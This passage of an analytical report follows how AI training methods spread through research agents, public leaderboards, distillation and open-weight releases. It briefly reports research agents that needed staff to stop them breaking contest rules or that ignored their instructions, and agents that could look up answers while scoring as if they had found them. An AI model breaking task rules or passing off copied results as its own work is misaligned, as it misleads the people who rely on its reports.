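Claude Code got at least two of its ideas from the contest's public stream of submissions. One was MuonEq, a variant that balances the rows of the matrix before the Newton–Schulz step. Codex mostly read the benchmark's past records and its own notes, and it first tried MuonEq about 74 hours after trying a very similar variant. Prime Intellect thinks this difference in reading explains much of the gap between the two agents. Claude Code found the other variant, Contra-Muon, by luck, when staff restarted it after it had stopped working and it fetched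 the latest submissions. Contra-Muon became part of the 2,930-step recipe.

The agents also needed a lot of human help. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on them, but also to stop them from breaking the contest's rules or fixating on one method. In the first run, Claude Code sat idle for about 22 hours waiting for instructions, even though its rules told it not to ask for any. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that agents can benefit from the public cycle, but only weak evidence that they can run it alone.

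Prime Intellect then put all its logs, notes and scripts online, so the agents' attempts, including the failures, became public material as well.

Prime Intellect cut the agents off from the internet in a follow-up, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026). It made 153 runs with 18 models, and some runs lasted more than a week. By then a contestant had submitted a claim of 2,600 steps. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps and reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to that claim. The second-best model, Opus 5, reached 2,920.

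GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments, which allows a rough comparison. It reached 2,950 steps in May with access to public submissions and 3,234 in August without them. But in May the agent also had Claude Code's notes, human help and much more time, which could explain most of the difference. Fable 5's result shows that a strong enough model can beat the May record without reading anything new.

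But even an offline agent can draw on published work in its model's training data. None of the August runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones. Prime Intellect points out that the models' training data ended at different dates, so some models had more papers to draw on than others. A developer that wanted to keep a published idea from an agent would have to remove it from the training data as well as block the agent's online access to it.

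Prime Intellect also tried a few runs in which agents could search for papers, and found those agents slightly less creative. Access to other people's work may make agents faster but narrow what they try. If many agents read the same leaderboard, they may all refine the same few ideas, much as the four post-training agents in the previous section settled on the same dataset within an hour.

### When an agent's result becomes the baseline

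Agent-made improvements have already entered the work of researchers who were not looking for them. In October 2026, Zhang and Yu tested a new version of Muon on nanochat, the public code base that Karpathy's autoresearch agents had tuned in several rounds. They chose nanochat because this tuning makes it a strong baseline for judging new methods.

Nanochat's optimizer descends from Muon. It combines a refined form of Newton–Schulz with NorMuon, which gives each row of a matrix its own step size. Zhang and Yu argue that NorMuon's row adjustment does almost nothing on square matrices. If the third step of Muon were exact, every row would already have the same size, leaving nothing to adjust. When they removed the adjustment from the square matrices in the attention layers, the model's prediction error stayed essentially the same.

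Their replacement, DGA-Muon, takes the step sizes from the raw gradients instead. On a model with 1.38 billion parameters, it lowered the error from 0.6924 to 0.6910 bits per byte and raised a composite test score from 0.2942 to 0.3089. DGA-Muon also had its own learning-rate schedule in the comparison, which may explain some of the gain.

Here, agents carried out one step in the public cycle. People invented Muon, other people modified it, Karpathy put it in nanochat, agents tuned nanochat, and two independent researchers, Zhang and Yu, used the tuned version to test the next modification. They needed only eight chips and the public code, and did not have to know which of nanochat's settings came from a person and which from an agent.

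### Agents that share with other agents

In the cases so far, people decided what to post and what to read. Several projects now let agents do both.

*Show HN* (austinbaggio, 2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, announced autoresearch@home on 11 March 2026. The project extends autoresearch to many computers. Its name recalls SETI@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to the search for extraterrestrial signals. Anyone with a suitable chip can join by giving a coding agent one line of instructions, and austinbaggio wrote that renting a chip for a day cost about as much as lunch. The agent reads the current best result, proposes a change, trains the model and publishes the result. If the change beats the current best, the new version becomes the baseline for every other agent. Failures also go into the shared record so that other agents need not repeat them.

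The project grew from 13 to more than 80 agents in four days and ran over 2,000 experiments, according to Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights*. These figures are best treated as approximate, because the article is a second-hand summary and its count of the experiments in Karpathy's original run differs from Kahn's reported count.

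The summary also describes a weakness of the method, which is that many of the reported improvements were small enough to be luck. One agent trained the same model 100 times from different random starting points and found that the error varied by about 0.002 bits per byte. Halving the batch size, the number of examples per correction, reduced the error by 0.007, well above that variation. If a result that could be luck becomes the baseline, every agent inherits a change that may do nothing or even do harm.

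The speedrun's organisers guard against this with their statistical test. Prime Intellect used a similar rule in August. An agent had to train its recipe eight times from starting points it could not alter, and the average error had to be below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the target of 3.28. An agent would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. However, eight runs cost eight times as much as one, and volunteers with a single chip have little reason to pay for them.

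Nobody owns autoresearch@home as a whole. The participants own their chips, the code is in a public repository, and Ensue, a service for storing shared data, holds the shared record of results. Ensue could shut off access to that record, and the participants would lose the quickest way to see each other's results. They would still have the code and any results they had already copied, and someone could set up another shared record.

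A year earlier, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) tried a more formal version of the same idea in *AgentRxiv*. They built a preprint server, an archive for papers that nobody has yet reviewed, for AI agents. An "agent laboratory" consists of several language models with roles such as PhD student and engineer, which search the literature, run experiments and write a paper. The laboratory uploads the paper to the server, where other laboratories can find it straight away. The server converts each paper and each search query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the papers whose numbers are closest to the query's.

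Schmidgall and Moor told one laboratory to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve problems from MATH-500, a mathematics test. The laboratory wrote 40 papers, and for each one it read five earlier papers by agents and five by people. The best technique raised the model's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%. Three laboratories that worked in parallel and shared their papers improved on the starting accuracy by 13.7% in relative terms, compared with 11.4% for the single laboratory. They also reached their result sooner, but used more computation for each discovery.

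The best technique also helped on other tests and with other models, by 3.3% on average. These improvements come from prompting and leave the model's weights and training unchanged, so they do not raise the training efficiency A. The researchers ran the server on their own machines and set the topic, so they could have ended the exchange at any time. *AgentRxiv* is better evidence that agents can build on each other's written reports than that an independent community of agents exists.

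*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes agents that form their own teams around promising ideas and share both successes and failures. With the same number of experiments, the teams reached a target error on a small language model 1.9 times as fast as autoresearch. Starting from an already tuned version, they found seven further improvements, while autoresearch found none. The agents also criticised each other's proposals before running them, so sharing was not the only difference. Ning and colleagues isolate the effect of sharing better by comparing results with and without a shared log, and their results also suggest that sharing helps.

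### Copying the search method

Search methods also spread through publication, sometimes within days. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025 without releasing its code. Six days later, a programmer outside Google published an open-source version with the same main parts (*OpenEvolve*, 2025).

The programmer tested OpenEvolve on a problem from Google's paper, packing 26 circles of any size into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve had reached a sum of 2.635. OpenEvolve started from a program that scored about 1.87, rose to 2.18 after ten generations and 2.32 after a hundred, and reached 2.634 once it began to call a standard mathematical optimization library.

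Unlike Google's team, the programmer knew from Google's paper that 2.635 was possible, and changed the instructions to suggest optimization techniques when the search stalled. The test also covers only one small problem that runs quickly on ordinary computers. It does not show that OpenEvolve could have found Google's tile-size rule, which required Google's chips and data from Google's own workloads. But Google had exclusive use of the search method for less than a week, and anyone could pay to use the Google and Anthropic language models that OpenEvolve used for circle packing.

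Four months later, Sakana AI, a company based in Tokyo, improved on the method with *ShinkaEvolve*, which needed only 150 attempts to beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing. It saves attempts by balancing building on high-scoring programs against exploring others, rejecting candidates that are too similar to earlier ones before testing them, and learning which of several language models gives the best proposals for the task. Needing fewer attempts matters most when each one takes a lot of computation, such as when scoring a candidate means training a model.

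Sakana AI then applied ShinkaEvolve to training language models. In a mixture of experts, some experts can end up with too much of the text and others with too little, so developers add a penalty for uneven use. After 30 generations, ShinkaEvolve had found a new penalty that beat an existing one that Sakana AI credits to DeepSeek. The new penalty reduced inefficient routing by 5.8%, raised scores on seven tests by 1.7% on average, and worked on models with five times as many active parameters. Sakana AI had copied a search method from one competitor and used it to improve another's published technique, and it then released its own code under a licence that allows free reuse.

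Agents can also copy answers. The summary of autoresearch@home mentions a related project whose agents could find the best known solutions to mathematical problems by searching public repositories. Whoever runs such an agent gets the solution even though the agent discovered nothing. This makes it hard to tell from a score alone whether an agent found an improvement or looked it up.

### What companies keep back

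Almost all publicly known use of Muon has been by Chinese companies that release their weights. Closed developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic may use it too. A company that keeps its recipe secret could have adopted Muon in 2024 without anyone outside noticing, so the dates above cover only publicly known use.

The Chinese reports contain enough detail for others to reuse and criticise the work. *MeqMuon* could compare the scaling constants in Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 because both companies had published them. Amsel and colleagues could explain why Muon worked for Moonshot because they knew how many dense layers its model has and how the company divides work among chips. Jianlin Su, a researcher at Moonshot, also wrote a separate account of why the company chose Muon. But such reports usually come without the training data, and a good optimizer cannot make up for missing data.

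Closed developers publish only part of their work. Google described AlphaEvolve but withheld its code and the tile-size rule. Sakana AI says ShinkaEvolve was meant to fix two limitations of earlier systems, one of which was that they were closed source. Anthropic and OpenAI describe tests of automated research in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's test has a model optimise the training of another model on an ordinary processor, and OpenAI's uses the NanoGPT speedrun on a single H100 chip for less than a day. From these documents, outsiders can learn how well a model does research on a small public task, but not what the company's agents have found in its own training code.

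Companies appear to withhold findings mainly for commercial reasons, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* noted. The decline in publication is much harder to measure, because outsiders cannot count findings that a company never mentions. If a company publishes fewer methods, it may be withholding more of them or discovering fewer.

A developer that withholds its own findings can still use Muon, Dion3 or the agents' public logs, so secrecy may widen its lead. Followers lose access to the withheld findings, but they can still improve on what other developers publish, now with the help of agents.

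A company that wants to keep a method to itself may also have to keep its success secret. Google released no code for AlphaEvolve, but competitors could learn from its paper that the approach worked, what the parts were and what score to aim for. That was enough for one programmer to build a working version in six days.

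## Distillation and open weights

The programmer who copied AlphaEvolve had to understand the method and rebuild it. Followers can also gain a capability without learning how its developer produced it, either by training their own model on a stronger model's answers (distillation) or by downloading a model whose developer has published the weights. The two routes often connect, because several companies that US developers accuse of distillation publish their own models' weights.

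### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean proposed in 2015 that a student model should learn to match its teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training reduces

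D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, and positive otherwise.

A developer can use this method with its own models, because it can see every probability. Outside customers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the seller's servers, and what they get back is mostly text. They can still collect the teacher's answers and train a student to predict them. For each token y that the teacher wrote, this training reduces

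L = −log q(y)

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "distillation" now usually means this simpler method. He adds that the original method does not work through an API, because the seller does not reveal the necessary information.

Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while an untrained student gives each word one third. The original method gives the student all three of the teacher's probabilities at once, while plain text gives it only one word per example, so it needs many examples to learn the probabilities. Both methods train the student towards the same probabilities. Using natural logarithms, D starts at 0.30 and can fall to zero. The average of L starts at 1.10 and can fall only to 0.80, because the teacher's output is itself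 uncertain, so it can also improve by 0.30.

The most valuable text is the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. A bare answer to a hard problem, such as 42, gives the student model one number to imitate and doesn't show how to reach it. A trace may contain thousands of tokens, and the student is trained to predict each one from those before it. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that answers without their reasoning tokens would be very hard to train on.

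Many sellers therefore hide the traces. Google at first showed users Gemini's traces but quickly stopped, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation was the likely reason. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of having gotten around the same kind of protection before releasing R1, DeepSeek's first well-known reasoning model.

A strong model can also help train another by grading its answers, cleaning up existing data, or writing practice problems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria and used the scores as rewards in training another model. Lambert doubts that this achieved much, because there were few samples and grading during training is messy.

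### What the student does not get

A teacher's answers do not reveal how its developer trained it. A company that distilled Gemini would not learn the tile-size rule that AlphaEvolve found, or which optimizer and data mix Google used. Distillation gives the student some of the results of the teacher's training, but it does not raise the efficiency of the student's own recipe, which is A in the formula for effective compute.

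A customer can also ask a strong model to do research that helps with the recipe. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and study model architecture, as well as for distillation. If so, Claude may have contributed to Alibaba's methods without disclosing any of Anthropic's. Anyone enforcing a limit on distillation would miss this use if they looked only for copied answers.

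The student also gets only part of the teacher's capability. It learns from the teacher's answers to the prompts its developer thought to write, and Lambert says finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of building such a dataset. More data from a better teacher does not always help. In many cases, researchers have seen a particular teacher's outputs make the student worse, and the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody expected to work well.

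A student can still overtake its teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was ahead of the larger Opus, which he credits largely to good distillation from unfinished internal versions of Opus. A student can also get ahead by learning from several teachers, starting from a better base model or receiving more training after distillation.

Distillation saves compute, but the student's developer still needs a great deal. Someone must first pre-train the student, although a developer can start from a model that another company has published. After the student has learned from the teacher's text, it usually goes through reinforcement learning:

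1. The student attempts a problem many times.
2. A program or another model scores the attempts.
3. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely.

The attempts have to come from the student, because the aim is to correct that model's own tendencies. Lambert says generating them takes most of the compute in this stage. The developer must therefore generate them on chips it owns or rents, however many of the teacher's answers it has collected.

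*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside Zyphra, an AI company that distils models, describes the teacher's data as a "cold start" for reinforcement learning. A model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, so it first imitates the teacher until it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to begin. A developer can also do without a teacher by having the model attempt each problem many times and training it on the best answers. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had only been pre-trained. This worked, though it was less efficient than starting from reasoning traces and the result was somewhat odd.

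### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training on Claude's answers without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it linked to the companies through network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Anthropic caught one campaign, by MiniMax, while it was still running. It says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

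OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. Just Security, an online publication on law and national security, reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around its restrictions and harvest its models' outputs.

Anthropic then reported much larger numbers. In June it accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity up to August, and Infobae lists the figures for each company.

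| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | company not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | company not named | over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | named again |

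The four September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges. Companies may have increased distillation between the two reports, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding it, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

Anthropic alleges that part of the traffic came from ordinary customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek, which forwarded some users' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. This would have supplied realistic prompts, which are otherwise hard to collect, but also sent users' private information to another company. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers.

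Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in these claims. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it has long supported US controls on chip exports. In its February post, it argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is, and that this strengthens the case for the controls. Outsiders cannot inspect the account data, so they must rely on Anthropic for the counts and the attribution. Even exact counts of the answers the companies collected would not measure how much their models improved.

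The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a stronger claim in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that distillation is the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and that the Chinese government probably knows about it. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

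The US government is a party to the dispute, and some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The advisory lists the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates their releases to August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1 came out. These two models could have contributed only to later versions. The agencies may have merged several campaigns into one list, but the error makes the rest of the list less reliable.

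The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 because of the timing. Anthropic reports only one distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos models. That case may be Zhipu's, since Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to use Fable but soon gave up. The public evidence for Fable's role in K3 is therefore weak, although the agencies may have unpublished information.

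Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, all sources independent of the accusers. It reported the results in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* in November 2026. In one 2024 case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages.

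The developers wrote these documents themselves, so the documents are better evidence that the practice is common than a rival's accusation is. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appeals to teams with few chips because they pay once for an expensive answer and can then reuse it in training as often as they like. But the documents cover particular projects, many of them academic, and don't show how much distilled data went into the companies' leading models.

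### How much of the followers' progress does distillation explain?

When US officials raised distillation at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but do not tell companies to distil American models. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits original changes to the architecture.

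A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert also doubts that distillation is crucial, though he thinks Anthropic is right to worry. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter for its next large model. For MiniMax and Moonshot, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and he thinks a dataset ten times that size would be reasonable. By this estimate, the two companies collected enough to meaningfully improve their models' post-training. Their gains would still depend on how well they selected the data and on the reinforcement learning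 that followed.

He expects distillation to matter less over time. It accounted for most of what a model gained after pre-training when developers did little reinforcement learning, but now it is the start of a much longer process. It still helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as advanced physics problems, where the leaders are far ahead.

Zyphra's essay argues that Chinese developers distil mainly because it is cheaper and easier than buying data from experts. US developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. China also has plenty of such experts, so its developers could buy similar data at home. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts only a temporary setback if Chinese developers lost access to the models they distil, with independent companies suffering more than large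 technology firms that have their own data.

These writers know the technical work well, but they have a stake in the question. Zyphra distils, and Lambert builds open models with data from other models. He has also worried about what would happen to academics if companies enforced their terms strictly. Their argument about reinforcement learning explains why distillation alone cannot produce a leading model, but we can't use it to estimate how many months a good cold start saves a company.

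The best evidence on that question is what happened when access became harder. In late November 2026, Reuters reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). One person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and another said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot's development.

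These reports count against the view that followers hardly need American models to learn from, but they rely on unnamed sources, and nobody has separated the effect of the safeguards from other problems with the same models. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that week, a smaller model that the company says matches others three or four times its size because of a new design. On this evidence, distillation gives followers cheaper data and probably saves them months on some capabilities, but a company that could only distil would not have built these models.

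The leaders still matter to the followers. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho argues that companies with little compute are unlikely to discover new methods faster than those with a lot. He points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. A follower that lost access to the answers of the leaders' models could still learn from the leaders' ideas.

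### Countermeasures and sanctions

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. These restrictions are mainly contractual, since distillation itself is not illegal. They are hard to enforce when the customer has hidden its identity and is in another country.

The companies therefore rely on technical measures. Anthropic looks for usage patterns that differ from a normal customer's, checks the identity of some account holders more strictly, and shares information with other AI companies and cloud providers. It is also working on ways to make its answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend similar measures, including subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive.

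Each measure has drawbacks. A single request from a distiller can look exactly like a legitimate one, so a strict filter may block honest customers, and an altered answer may mislead someone wrongly suspected. Distillation also needs little data compared with normal traffic. Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard* reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek had shown that fewer than a million samples from a stronger model could greatly improve a smaller one.

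A developer could prevent most distillation of its best model by offering the model only inside its own products. Lambert thinks no leading company will do this soon, because customers want an API and would go to a competitor that offered one. A company loses little by keeping a training method secret, since customers never see it, but it makes money from a model by letting people use it.

Developers also cannot stop distillation individually. When answers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to obtain, Moonshot started distilling from Google's and Meta's models, according to The Business Times. A safeguard at one company may only lead a follower to distil from another company's model, unless the other companies with comparable models adopt it too. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) concludes that the United States will not defeat the trade in access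 because the trade is so large.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July 2026 that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. In November a new rule began to require licences when Chinese companies use large amounts of advanced US chips in data centres abroad. The rule targets compute rather than distillation, but followers need compute to use what they distil. Moonshot rents most of its compute overseas, and it expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

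Chinese developers have asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers, one person told Reuters. Both involve the same technical process, so any rule has to depend on the amount of use, its purpose or the agreement between buyer and seller.

### What a download permits

Anyone with suitable chips can run a published model without an account or contact with its developer. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K2, takes two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or half a terabyte at four bits. Either version fits on an ordinary hard drive, although running the model takes a far more expensive machine.

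Running a model is much cheaper than developing one. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities of how models like GPT-3 spread up to 2022, estimated that even the largest practical deployment would cost about 20% as much in compute as development (range 10% to 68%). At the time, running BLOOM, an open model of GPT-3's size, for a day cost around $240 and produced 150 million words. The same amount of text from GPT-3 through OpenAI's API cost $4,000.

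Other companies can run the model for customers too. Moonshot and DeepSeek were short of chips in 2025 and struggled to serve their users. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that open weights helped them because hosting services abroad could run the models on chips that the Chinese companies could not easily buy. So a developer's shortage of compute doesn't stop others from using its model.

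The owner of a copy can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a trade or a language, and it can weaken the developer's safety training. The four Athanor agents fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base.

An open model is a better teacher than an equally capable closed one. Anyone who runs it can see all its reasoning traces and probabilities, which makes the original form of distillation possible. In one newer version, the student generates its own answers and developers use the teacher's probabilities to correct it at each token. This addresses the mismatch between the teacher's text and the text the student tends to generate. Lambert says that post-training now depends more on such methods, with several teachers at once, and that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them.

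Open models may contribute most to the spread of AI-discovered improvements when used as research agents. Programs such as AIDE² supply the search procedure, and an open model can supply the proposals. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's models a commercial success. By contrast, it says, nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. A computer security test listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an early sign of what such agents can do on their own. In it, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

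A company that runs GLM-5.3 on its own chips can't suddenly lose access to the model, as it could if it rented Claude or GPT for this kind of search, and no outsider sees which improvements its agents find. But it knows only what Z.ai has disclosed in its technical reports about how it trained the model.

### Why nobody can undo a release

When a developer finds a fault in a model it serves through an API, it can correct the fault for every customer, restore an earlier version or shut the model down. With open weights, it can only publish a new version and ask people to switch. Users who prefer the old behaviour, including those who want to exploit the fault, can keep the old file. The weights contain no mechanism for disabling them remotely, and a user with full control of the file could remove such a mechanism if it were added.

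A licence can forbid certain uses of open weights, but it can be enforced only against people a court can identify and reach. A government that wanted to recall a released model would have to find every copy.

Users also turn their copies into new models. They fine-tune the weights, merge them with those of other models, compress them to run on smaller machines, and train other models, called students, on the original's answers. A student may have a different architecture and share no weights with the original, so a search for copies of the file would not find it. Recalling every copy of the original would still leave these new models in use.

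A developer that wants to limit access to a model's weights has to do so before releasing them openly. Meta gave OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, only to researchers who applied for it, and Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could obtain it this way. This limited the number of copies, but any approved researcher could have leaked the weights. A developer can also delay release to give others time to prepare, and extend the delay if it discovers a danger, but it can't take the weights back once it has released them.

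A published model becomes less important with age, because it stays as capable as it was while the frontier moves on. This helps if the concern is who leads, but less if the concern is a fixed level of ability, such as being able to find improvements to a training recipe. Once an open model has reached that level, later progress elsewhere does not remove the ability.

### How far open weights lag behind

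GPT-3 is the best-documented early case. OpenAI published its paper in May 2020, and DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Meta released OPT-175B, an equally good model with downloadable weights, after 23 months, in May 2022. Rethink Priorities found that the main obstacle to matching GPT-3 was compute, followed by expertise. Data and algorithmic ideas were not significant obstacles, because data was cheap by comparison and most of the ideas were public.

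GPT-3 became easier to replicate while other developers were trying to match it. Rethink Priorities estimated that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B. Total compute, including experiments and failed attempts, cost an estimated $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. Meta's core team had 11 people, compared with 25 at OpenAI. Better chips explain part of the saving, and public software and research made the work easier. Rethink Priorities calls this process a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of datasets, tools and smaller models leads to the spread of the large model itself.

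Followers at that time had to train such a model from scratch, and the study does not list distillation among the main routes. Today they can start from published weights and distill from several teacher models. The lag has become much shorter, but there are too few cases to show how much each change contributed.

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open model's score on a test, finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and counting the time between the two releases. Epoch AI does this kind of comparison with its Capabilities Index. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

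| What the comparison covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to OPT-175B, 2020 to 2022 | 23 months | Rethink Priorities |
| GPT-4 to Llama-3-405B, 2023 to 2024 | more than a year | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* |
| General capability, average published in October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.4, June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
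| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The newest estimates of the lag are the longest since Llama-3-405B, but they cover narrower skills, so they don't prove that the overall lag is growing. The UK's AI Security Institute has put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, which agrees with Epoch's result. General indexes may also overrate open models. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference could come from the hosting services that run open models for the private tests, since a badly configured service lowers the score.

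A small change in a score can move the measured lag of open models by months. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5 had reached 150.0 more than eight months earlier. Kimi's score puts it at least five months behind, but if it had scored 1.6 points lower, the lag would have been over eight months. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi, 148 to 159, is far wider than that difference. Both lags exceed Epoch's four-month average, so the rule for matching models can matter as much as the scores.

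Each figure measures how long a follower took to reach a level the leaders had already passed. When GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The figures also count only from the date a company releases its model. Some companies keep stronger models for internal use, for example to produce training data, so their research agents may be further ahead of the open ones than the table suggests.

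Individuals have to wait somewhat longer, because the largest open models need several data-centre chips to run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models' performance within a year. By these estimates, a capability that one closed developer offers today will be available to well-equipped organisations in well under a year, and to people with a good home computer perhaps a few months later.

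### From a closed model to everyone

Distillation and open weights can form a chain. A closed developer sells access to its model, and a follower trains a student model partly on that model's answers. The follower publishes the student's weights, and other developers run the student, fine-tune it or use it as a teacher.

Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives an example of the last step. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, pre-trained its model Inkling independently, then began post-training it on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's release terms allowed this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the same use of their models' answers. If Moonshot had earlier trained on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, Inkling may have learned indirectly from Claude in a way that was lawful for Thinking Machines.

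Nobody outside Moonshot can say how much of Kimi's ability came from Anthropic's models. Anthropic's February allegation does not establish which Kimi model the 3.4 million exchanges helped to train, and Moonshot also used its own data and reinforcement learning. Sequoia invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in arguing that American developers should be free to learn from American models. The Inkling case nevertheless shows that developers in China and the United States learn from each other's models, and that the country where a model was built is a poor guide to where its abilities came from.

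Developers lose information and control at each step of the chain. Anthropic can watch how a customer uses Claude and close the account, but it cannot see how a follower uses the answers it has collected. The follower, in turn, cannot see what people do with the weights it publishes. Collecting the answers does not copy the safeguards that the original developer built into its service, so each new developer has to add its own. Anthropic warns that once a student model's weights are published, its capabilities spread beyond any single government's control. This is true of open-weight models generally, distilled or not.

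A closed developer can interrupt the chain only at its start, by refusing access to its newer models. Student models that others have already published can still serve as teachers, so a follower that can no longer get Claude's answers can train on answers from Kimi or GLM instead.

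## Staff movement, leaks and independent rediscovery

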